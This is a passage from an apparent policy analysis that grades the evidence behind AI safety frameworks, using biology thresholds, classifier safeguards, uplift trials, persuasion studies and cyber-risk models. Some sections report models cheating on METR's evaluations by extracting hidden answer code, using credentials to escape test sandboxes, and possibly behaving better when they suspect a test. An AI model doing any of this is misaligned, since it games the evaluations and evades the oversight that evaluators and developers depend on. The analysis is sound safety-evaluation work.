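Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that even such a power would be premature. He considers a system in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and must halt development if it can't. His main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to approve,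 and companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". He also argues that blocking deployment comes too late, because a company's discoveries could be stolen and misused even if it never released the model.

His main objection is strongest where the argument for safety depends on the model being aligned. It is weaker for models that fail a well-designed rule-out test, because the company only has to show that the model can't do the harm. As models improve, fewer will fail such tests, and more of the argument will depend on safeguards and alignment, where the evidence is weakest. Still, a written case would show an auditor where the evidence was insufficient. The stamp of approval is misleading mainly if an auditor who finds such a gap has to approve the model anyway.

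### A precise measure that is far from harm

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, also suggested industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human capabilities. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going further. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI proposed measuring capability using perplexity alongside other evaluations.

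Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave each correct piece a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and one that gave each a probability of one in two would have a perplexity of 2.

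This is almost the opposite of the High threshold in biology. Perplexity is easy to calculate and gives nearly the same result every time, so it does well at level 1, but it has no direct connection to anyone getting hurt. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the measure misses capability gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and that values are hard to compare between companies. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

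Perplexity could still work as a tripwire, much as training compute does in the AI Act. A developer whose model's perplexity fell below an agreed value would have to produce better evidence. It would be a mistake to treat a perplexity above that value as evidence that a model is safe.

### Comparing OpenAI's commitments

The table uses the same two grades as for the EU's Code and SB 53. Where OpenAI has described a requirement only in a post, "comply" means doing what the post describes.

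| Commitment | Level of the claim | Least evidence that would comply |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework: decide whether a model is High in biology and chemistry | 2 | Level 1: automated proxy scores below marks set in advance |
| Preparedness Framework: decide whether a model is Critical for self-improvement | 2 | Level 2 if OpenAI measures its own pace of progress; no test named for the earlier warning sign |
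| Preparedness Framework: release a High model only if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | 5 | Level 1 tests of the safeguards, a written report and an internal group's confidence |
| Preparedness Framework: halt development of a Critical model until a safeguard standard exists | 4 | The company's own finding that the model is Critical, and a standard it writes itself |
| Governance framework: deploy only if the remaining risk is acceptable | 5 | Level 1 proxy tests, a margin of unstated size and a written justification |
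| Governance framework: keep the risk of harmful manipulation acceptable | 5 | None named before release |
| September guidelines: make a safety case before training continues | 5 | None fixed yet; full safety cases are an aspiration |
| November post: pass a safety review before the next stage | 4 | A review, with "stronger evidence" of aligned behaviour |

The gap between claim and evidence widens as models become more dangerous. While a model is weak, OpenAI only has to show that the model lacks an ability, and an easy test can do that fairly well. Once the model is rated High, OpenAI has to show that safeguards will hold against attackers it hasn't encountered, using tests and thresholds it chooses itself. The claim rises from level 2 to level 5, but the minimum evidence required is still a set of tests, plus a written argument.

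The self-improvement threshold has the smallest gap because OpenAI can observe self-improvement itself. It could also narrow the gap for biology by deciding what share of novices a model must help to reach the threshold, and by running laboratory studies on some models that scored low. Neither step would show that the safeguards prevent harm, but OpenAI would then know how often its automated tests miss a model that needs safeguards.

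## Grading the evidence in a published model report

Developers apply their safety frameworks to particular models in model reports. The summary of the model report for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons in four sentences. They contain a claim about the model's abilities, a comparison with another model, a reason and a decision about safeguards.

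Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of an earlier Anthropic model report, describes CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 depends largely on whether the model could replace the rare experts needed to design novel weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

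### A verdict by comparison

The CB-1 verdict doesn't need much evidence. If Anthropic is wrong about it, the main harm is that safeguards will block some biologists' harmless questions. A mistake about CB-2 is more serious, because the company might rely on safeguards meant for a lesser danger when it releases a model that could help design a new pathogen. The claim that Opus 5.5 lacks CB-2 capabilities is at level 2, so the evidence should show that Anthropic's tests would have flagged a model that had them.

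The summary supports the claim by comparing Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier. Across the company's evaluations, Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several of the weaknesses Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier release explains that Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards for general use.

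This is close to the "similarly safe or safer" argument in Appendix 2 of the EU's Code, except that the Code requires the new model to score no higher than the old one. "Only modestly" different is a looser condition, and whether it is good enough depends on how far Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold. Suppose CB-2 began at 100 on some ideal scale. A slightly more capable model would still be well short if Mythos 5.1 stood at 60, but it might reach the threshold if Mythos 5.1 stood at 97.

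Anthropic used a similar comparison in July, when it judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical and biological risk than Claude Mythos 5. In June, Anthropic had described its CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5 as much less clear than its judgements on earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to company policy since the previous risk report. Verdicts from before and after the change may therefore not be comparable.

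### The exercise with human teams

One figure for Opus 5.5 appears in the system card for its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the card's account of an exercise with human participants. Sixteen people worked on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and sixteen on one about rare-earth elements. Both scenarios are presumably safe stand-ins for weapons research. The participants had the model's help and apparently a 16-hour limit, and graders scored the teams' reports.

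| Evidence | Result | Comparison | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders' estimate of how long the same work would take without the model | 15 working days for Mythos 5.2 | 8.4 working days for Opus 5.5 | 1 |
| Participants' opinion on whether they could have finished in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2 | Impossible, according to 13 of 16 (bacteriophages) and 14 of 16 (rare earths) | Their own guess about working alone | 1 |
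| Graders' scores for feasibility | No report above 3 out of 10 | All reports to date | 1 |
| Observed faults in Mythos 5.2's judgement | Irrelevant literature, exaggerated novelty | Earlier models with similar faults | 1 |
| All chemical and biological evaluations of Opus 5.5 | Modest differences | Mythos 5.1 | 1, plus an argument by comparison |

The table has no column for thresholds. Mowshowitz objects that readers need to know what kind of higher number would have triggered CB-2.

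The first two rows suggest that the models help a great deal. Fifteen working days of eight hours is 120 hours. If the graders were counting team time, Mythos 5.2 made its teams 7.5 times as fast, and Opus 5.5 made its teams about four times as fast if they also had 16 hours. However, these figures rely on estimates of how long the work would have taken, not measurements. The speedup is also less worrying than it sounds because graders considered the teams' plans barely feasible.

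The participants' opinions are even weaker evidence. Thirteen out of 16 is 81%, with a 95% interval from about 57% to 93%, and teammates probably didn't form their opinions independently. A comparison group working without the model would have provided a measurement instead of guesses.

The last two rows on the exercise support the verdict that the models fall short of CB-2. No report has scored above 3 for feasibility, not even the one with the best overall score, which came from a team of bacteriophage experts. A score of 3 is reassuring only if a team that could design a new weapon would have scored higher. The scores may be low because the graders were strict or because nobody can write a workable plan in 16 hours.

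Anthropic could check this by having the graders score a legitimate research plan that later worked, written up to the same length and level of detail, without telling them where it came from. If it got an 8, a 3 would be evidence of a weak plan. If it also got a 3, the exercise couldn't tell a good plan from a bad one. Anthropic has not judged any of the models named so far to be CB-2, so it has no confirmed case on which to measure the exercise's sensitivity, and every row therefore stays at level 1.

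Even at level 1, teams reported significant difficulties with the product and its tools, which the model may not have caused. A model can look weaker than it is if the software around it keeps failing.

The human judgements also come from a small number of people. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1, three experts gave feedback on how much it might help with chemical weapons. Experts with the same training who read the same conversations are likely to miss the same things, and outside evaluators could help catch them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the external evaluators of the model. The system card's summary cites external testing in support of its finding on AI research but mentions none for chemical and biological weapons.

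### The sentence that carries the conclusion

Anthropic moves from level 1 evidence to a level 2 conclusion in one sentence of the Opus 5.5 summary, which states that the model's weaknesses "limit its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise". The short linking argument here is that designing a novel weapon takes expert judgement, which the attackers lack and the model can't supply.

The step in Anthropic's argument most open to challenge is the claim that attackers can't tell the model's good ideas from its bad ones. A well-funded group might recruit one competent scientist who can. The model would then save that person time without replacing anyone. The argument is strongest for attackers with no expertise, but CB-2 is partly about attackers who have some.

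Opus 5.5 did not improve on "several" of the disqualifying weaknesses, so it may have improved on others. If any one weakness is enough to keep a model below CB-2, those improvements would make no difference. But if the weaknesses are disqualifying only in combination, each improvement would bring the model closer to the threshold.

Anthropic's August risk report makes a much fuller argument about misalignment, set out in eight numbered claims. The third is that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". It depends on four smaller claims, two of which conclude only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Four weak reasons can together provide strong support only if no single flaw would undermine them all. Numbering the claims lets a critic check whether they share an assumption, such as that a misaligned model would show detectable signs of misalignment.

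A numerical threshold also makes it easier to dispute a developer's conclusion, because other estimates can be compared with it. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work because of AI, and it reported that its internal measures showed no such doubling for Opus 5.5. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated a few days before the Mythos 5.2 review that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. The estimate was for a different internal model, which he considers reasonably close in capability. He argues that Anthropic therefore can't be confident that it is below the threshold. People can still disagree about how to treat an estimate of 1.9 when the threshold is 2.

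In February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its framework, which deliberately puts less emphasis on sharp thresholds for ruling a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the model report for Claude Mythos Preview. That model had also reached the top score on many of the concrete tests, so more depended on expert judgement.

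Mowshowitz calls the resulting decisions "vibes", though he thinks most are good and agrees with the CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.2. He objects that a series of small improvements might never look large enough to trigger the threshold. The graders estimated that the time saved rose by almost 80% between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, but the verdict did not change.

### Grading the safeguards

Because Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, it relies on safeguards to keep novices from using those capabilities. According to the fourth sentence of the summary, the company is releasing the model with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. This statement reports a decision and is at level 4. It also implies a level 5 claim, that the safeguards are adequate for Opus 5.5 too.

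The main biological safeguards are classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic maintains that the safeguards are just as robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). That could be true, but the drop in blocks doesn't show it. Suppose that 1,000 earlier blocks included 10 dangerous requests. A better classifier could stop blocking 400 harmless requests, while a worse one could stop blocking 396 harmless requests and 4 dangerous ones. Blocks would fall by 40% either way. Anthropic would have to run both versions on requests already known to be dangerous to show which had happened.

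Even a measured detection rate depends on what counts as harmful. Since June 2026, Anthropic has had Claude assess each conversation for signs of harm after it answers. This monitoring does not block anything. BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that, on Fable 5, the check catches 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

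The 78% sensitivity was measured against another classifier's results. If that higher-compute classifier finds only 80% of all harmful conversations, and the lower-compute check finds none of the remaining 20%, the check's true sensitivity is 62% (0.78 × 0.8). The 78% is good evidence that the check can catch much of what the higher-compute classifier catches, but it doesn't measure how much harmful use Anthropic detects.

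A classifier also has to be running to catch dangerous exchanges. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the company's biological classifiers were not running on those chats, over a period of 11 months. The Anthropic report that disclosed the gap also downgraded a verdict the company had reached in February. Test results for the classifiers, however good, did not apply to those chats, though the gap doesn't mean that any contractor did anything dangerous. If a classifier catches 95% of the dangerous exchanges it screens but screens only 90% of traffic, it catches about 86% of dangerous exchanges overall, and fewer if dangerous users seek out the traffic it doesn't screen.

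What the user gets after a block also matters. Help Net Security reports that when Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, Opus 5 answers it instead. In his post *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz notes that Opus 5 looked marginally better than Mythos 5 on virology, and asks why Fable needs stronger biology classifiers if Opus 5 doesn't. Anthropic's explanation was that Opus 5 is weaker in other ways, because it wastes effort checking its own work and overcomplicates tasks.

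That may be right, and Opus 5 has its own protections. But the benefit of the block then depends on Opus 5 being less useful to an attacker, and the virology scores don't support that.

### One model, three time horizons

Testers can also get very different results from the same runs. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. The model kept cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

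The time horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable |

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the testers discard the four cheating attempts. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so each rule gives a different time horizon. Discarding attempts also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours.

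None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting every cheat as a failure can make it look less capable than it is. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with software work it didn't do, although someone worried about hacking might reasonably want to count the exploits. If a framework set its threshold at 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below it under the first rule and above it under the other two. The developer should therefore choose the rule before seeing the results.

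METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. The conclusion is at level 2, and METR's own test contributes little to it. Relying on other evidence is reasonable when a measurement fails, and METR is open about doing so. But OpenAI supplied the other scores, and a trend is poor evidence about a model that might depart from it.

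OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's post. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### What a low score can hide

A model can get a low score because it can't do the task, because the test measures something else, or because the testers didn't draw out its full ability. The last two causes compound each other. In the earlier illustration, a low score on a test with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.9 cut the chance of a dangerous capability from 20% to about 1.4%. Now suppose there is only a 60% chance that the testers elicited the model fully, and that the test always misses a dangerous model that they elicited poorly. The effective sensitivity becomes

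0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57

and the chance that a model with a low score is dangerous is

(0.2 × 0.43) ÷ (0.2 × 0.43 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 11%

Poor elicitation has made the same score on the same test about eight times less reassuring.

In one of Anthropic's automated tests for CB-2, a model has to design RNA sequences. Mythos 5.1 had up to two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Anthropic told the human participants to spend no more than two to three hours. Although these limits look similar, the result doesn't show whether more tokens would have raised the model's score. Testing it with several token allowances would help to show this. Suppose that human experts score 60 and a model scores 45 with one million tokens, 51 with four million and 57 with sixteen million. The first result alone suggests a safe gap, but the trend across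 all three suggests that another fourfold increase in tokens would close it.

Models can also behave differently when they suspect a test. Anthropic put recent models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off test environment). A model could solve most of them only by escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1, Help Net Security reports. With this many scenarios, a drop that large is not random noise. However, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

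Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model behaving well because it thinks someone is watching. This probably doesn't explain all of it, since Opus 5.5 expressed suspicion less often but had nearly the same escape rate, 3.3%.

METR raises the same difficulty about GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's overt misbehaviour partly reassured METR, because OpenAI had noticed and reported the incidents. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. Testers would then have to distinguish good behaviour from hidden misbehaviour, which METR thinks requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, beyond what they get in a traditional pre-release evaluation.

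### What eight developers report

Anthropic's reports are among the more detailed ones. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared elicitation practice for one model from each of eight developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported at least some of the methods that the Code gives as examples. For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, every entry is "Not Mentioned". xAI had already announced that it would sign the Code's safety chapter, which contains the elicitation requirement.

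If a report gives a low score without describing elicitation, readers can't tell whether the testers tried once or fifty times.

The three developers that did report their methods used different numbers of attempts. Anthropic gave results for 5 attempts on a virology test, OpenAI for 12 on hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind for between 10 and 50 on its cybersecurity tests. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt would solve it at least once about 23% of the time with 5 attempts, 46% with 12 and 92% with 50. Readers therefore can't meaningfully compare two companies' success rates unless both companies state the number of attempts.

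How testers divide their time also matters. For tests of machine-learning research, Google DeepMind's report mentioned 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours. Both sets add up to about 32 hours, but the shorter runs favour a model that occasionally gets lucky, while the longer ones favour a model that can recover from its mistakes.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 shows that an accurate disclosure can still be of little help. OpenAI stated that it applied custom training, prompting and supporting software "where relevant", without specifying which evaluations used which technique. Some of the custom training produced versions of the model that rarely refuse. A reader therefore couldn't tell whether a low biology score meant that the model lacked the knowledge or that it refused to answer.

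Reporting standards such as STREAM could fix some of this by getting developers to publish the same details in the same form. For the exercise with human teams, the most useful additions would be the CB-2 cut-off Anthropic had in mind before it began, the number of graders and how closely they agreed, and the score a workable plan would get. Anthropic could publish the first two if it kept records of them. The third would require a new experiment, and without it even a complete report of the exercise would be level 1 evidence.

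## Checking the step from test scores to harm

Anthropic's exercise with human teams ended in written reports, and nobody knew what score a workable plan would have earned. An experiment in which people carry out the work to the end avoids that problem because the result, such as whether cells grow, can be observed directly. Such experiments can show whether a high score translates into something a person can do.

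### Novices in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts, practising the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The chatbots ran without safety classifiers, so the trial tested what the models could contribute without that protection.

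Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. They worked alone, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff told them the goal of each task but not the method, and participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The core sequence had three tasks: keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling two rings of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

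Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The chatbots seemed to help more along the way. In cell culture, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the chatbot group than of the internet group reached the step. Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks (the core three plus pipetting and measuring RNA) in one statistical model. In that analysis, a person with chatbots was an estimated 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the planned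 comparison.

Benchmark results at the time suggested a much bigger effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their performance on that test. In a companion survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of people with chatbots and 12% of people without them would complete the core sequence.

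One explanation for the gap is that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The chatbot group first requested materials sooner, but its requests were no more likely to be correct. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, which makes sense for sterile technique because it is easier to copy from a video than from a paragraph.

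Participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten never uploaded an image, though a photo of sick-looking cells is an obvious thing to ask about. But participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to make the comparison.

### What the null result leaves open

This trial's result is compatible with chatbots either helping or hindering novices, so it would be wrong to report it as "AI gives no help". The chatbot group's success rate on the core sequence was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's rate of 6.6% is taken as fixed, that interval corresponds to a success rate with chatbots of between 1.6% and 17%. Two more successes in the chatbot group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%.

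The trial was too small to reliably detect the effect it was designed to find. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group would finish. They calculate that, at the rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial doesn't show that the models were dangerous either. The interval around the 1.42 estimate includes values below 1, which would mean the chatbots hindered participants, and the probability that they helped at all was 85.5% under the statistical model. Even if 1.42 were exactly right, someone would have to decide whether it counts as "meaningful counterfactual assistance", because OpenAI's High threshold doesn't specify a number.

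A trial meant to support a safety claim would need a different design. The researchers would first choose the largest effect they were willing to accept, and then recruit enough people to rule out anything bigger. Say that a regulator would accept anything short of a doubling in the success rate, that 6.6% of novices succeed unaided, and that the model in fact gives no help. To have a 90% chance of demonstrating this, with a two-sided 95% interval, each group would need roughly

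n ≈ [2 × (1 − 0.066) ÷ 0.066] × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln 2)² ≈ 620 people

That is about eight times the size of the Massachusetts trial, which was the largest of its kind. An easier task would require fewer participants, because more of them would finish, but it would also be less like the dangerous task.

Participants had an easier task than a real attacker because they did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. However, they had only eight weeks and could not ask another person for help. SecureBio also expects that the first people to misuse AI in this way would already be almost capable of an attack, and a trial with novices provides little evidence about them.

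The result does not carry over to 2026 models. Participants mainly used models available in June 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4; GPT-5 became available on day 28. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate, and point out that newer biology-specific systems make far fewer errors in sequence analysis. Those errors held participants back in the DNA task. A model that avoided them might raise the completion rate a lot, or participants might get stuck on producing the virus instead.

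### Written answers from the same generation of models

Zhang and colleagues tested novices with an overlapping set of models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, but on tasks done at a computer. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Across eight sets of tasks, access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The paper's figure of "4.16× more accurate" is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy.

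The effect on test scores is still large. On a test about human pathogens, novices with AI scored 0.41, compared with 0.10 for novices without it and 0.31 for experts without it. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison.

Similar models therefore more than tripled novices' accuracy on written and computer tasks but made no clear difference to whether people could produce a virus in a laboratory. The two results are hard to compare because the studies recruited different people, and only ten participants did the multiple-choice and written tasks in the first study. Still, the most obvious explanation is that knowing how to do something is different from being able to do it. One of the computer tasks also fits this explanation. When participants already had the key scientific paper, access to AI didn't improve their scores, perhaps because much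 of its value lies in finding such information. But this is weak evidence because the task's instructions contained mistakes.

Anthropic's own trials in 2025 also assessed written work. They tested how much Claude helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon, with experts grading the plans. According to Zhang and colleagues, the trials found notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to place Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Earlier trials of this kind had as few as eight to ten participants.

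A grade reflects what an expert thinks would work, so a novice could get a high mark for a plan and then contaminate the first batch of cells. Anthropic's decision to add safeguards on this evidence was reasonable, since waiting for a laboratory trial would have left the model less protected. Using a low grade from ten people as proof that a model is safe would be much less reasonable.

A model's own score doesn't set a reliable upper or lower limit on what its users can do. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.49 working alone, while novices with access to several models scored 0.25. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices with AI scored 0.28 and the best model alone scored 0.21.

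### Patients and doctors

The same gap appears in medicine, where a high score suggests benefit rather than harm. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. The models did well when they worked through the scenarios alone. According to *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024), which summarises the results, people who used the models chose the right kind of care no more often than the control group and were worse at identifying the relevant conditions. Some users left out information that the model needed, and some had trouble using its suggestions.

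Medical training doesn't necessarily solve this. The same paper describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, although the model did well on its own.

A hospital that bought a chatbot because of its exam results would therefore risk overestimating the benefit, just as a regulator who relied on a virology benchmark might overestimate the danger. The gap between a model's test scores and what people achieve with it may not last, because much of it comes from how people use the model. They could learn to use it better, or developers could build software that asks the right questions for them. The trials also used invented scenarios, so even they don't show what happens to sick people.

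### Persuasion, where researchers can count the outcome

Persuasion is easier to study than the release of a pathogen because it can safely take place in an experiment. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford. Participants held text conversations with a human or an AI without being told which.

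In the fourth experiment, persuaders asked participants to donate to Save the Children. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. The persuaders were Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023.

Compared with people who had chatted about a neutral subject, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The difference between the AI and the canvasser was 14.7 pence (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). The outcome is the donation itself, so no expert has to interpret a grade.

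Three of the experiments measured opinions, which is easier than measuring behaviour. The AI moved people's views on UK policies further than every group of humans did, including champion debaters, whom it beat by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. But opinion is a questionable proxy for behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI's effects on attitudes and on actions were uncorrelated. In that work, the information-packed conversations that changed opinions most were less effective at getting people to take political action. A test of opinions alone could therefore rank two models in the wrong order for a risk such as fraud.

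The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Fading matters less for fraud, which needs only one payment, than for a political campaign, which needs the effect to last until polling day or has to repeat the conversation shortly before it.

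Persuading paid volunteers who had agreed to the conversation to donate £1 to a good cause is very different from manipulating somebody out of their savings. Even so, the experiment weakens the case for relying on monitoring after release to address manipulation, as OpenAI's governance framework does, because a developer could run a similar study on an unreleased model. The developer might also learn which safeguards to try. When the researchers limited the AI to the message length and writing speed of human debaters, it was no more persuasive than debaters coached to compete with it.

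### From a benchmark score to expected losses

When researchers can't observe the harm, they can try to calculate it. The EU's Code requires developers to model and estimate risk but accepts a one-word answer. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, show what a full numerical version involves. Most of the core team worked at SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management. They modelled nine kinds of cyber attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states, in six steps:

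1. Choose a scenario with an attacker, a target and a method, such as a criminal group using ransomware against small companies.
2. Divide the attack into stages, such as getting into the network and moving through it, using a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics called MITRE ATT&CK.
3. Estimate how many attackers there are, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage a success does, all without AI.
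4. Choose a benchmark to represent the AI's ability. The two in the study are Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws.
5. Ask experts how each estimate would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given benchmark task.
6. Draw random values from the experts' ranges many times over, and combine them into a distribution of yearly losses.

The central calculation is much like the one Anterola and colleagues use for cyber attacks, with the attempts counted per attacker:

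expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product, because the attacker has to get through every stage:

P(success) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × … × P(last stage, given the one before)

Small improvements therefore add up quickly. Take 100 groups that each make ten attempts a year, with six stages, a 60% chance of passing each one, and $1 million of damage per success. The chance of success is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, and the expected loss is about $47 million a year. If AI raises each stage to 70% and attracts another 20 groups, the chance of success becomes 11.8% and the expected loss about $141 million. No single change looks alarming, but the loss triples. (These numbers are invented to show the method.)

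Murray and colleagues found that the best AI of autumn 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. At that time, the leading models solved 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. Expected losses were higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. None of the four factors consistently drove the increase. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

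### What the numbers rest on

| Input | Source | Measured or judged? |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Published test results | Measured |
| Difficulty of each benchmark task | Fastest human solving time for Cybench; rankings by an AI, partly checked by an expert, for BountyBench | Partly measured |
| Attackers, attempts, success and damage without AI | Police, government and industry data, case studies and expert review | Partly measured, from sparse data |
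| Change in each factor with AI | Nine human experts for one scenario; simulated experts for all nine | Judged |
| Attackers' access to the AI | Assumed to be complete, as if safeguards did not work | Assumed |

The fourth row, which connects the test score to harm, rests entirely on opinion. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The ransomware scenario alone could require 50 estimates from each of the nine, so for the other eight scenarios the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different experts.

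Where both kinds of expert estimated the same scenario, the humans predicted much larger increases in risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. The humans were not always consistent either. One gave an estimate with AI that was a third of their estimate without it, and another gave the same answer for every level of task difficulty.

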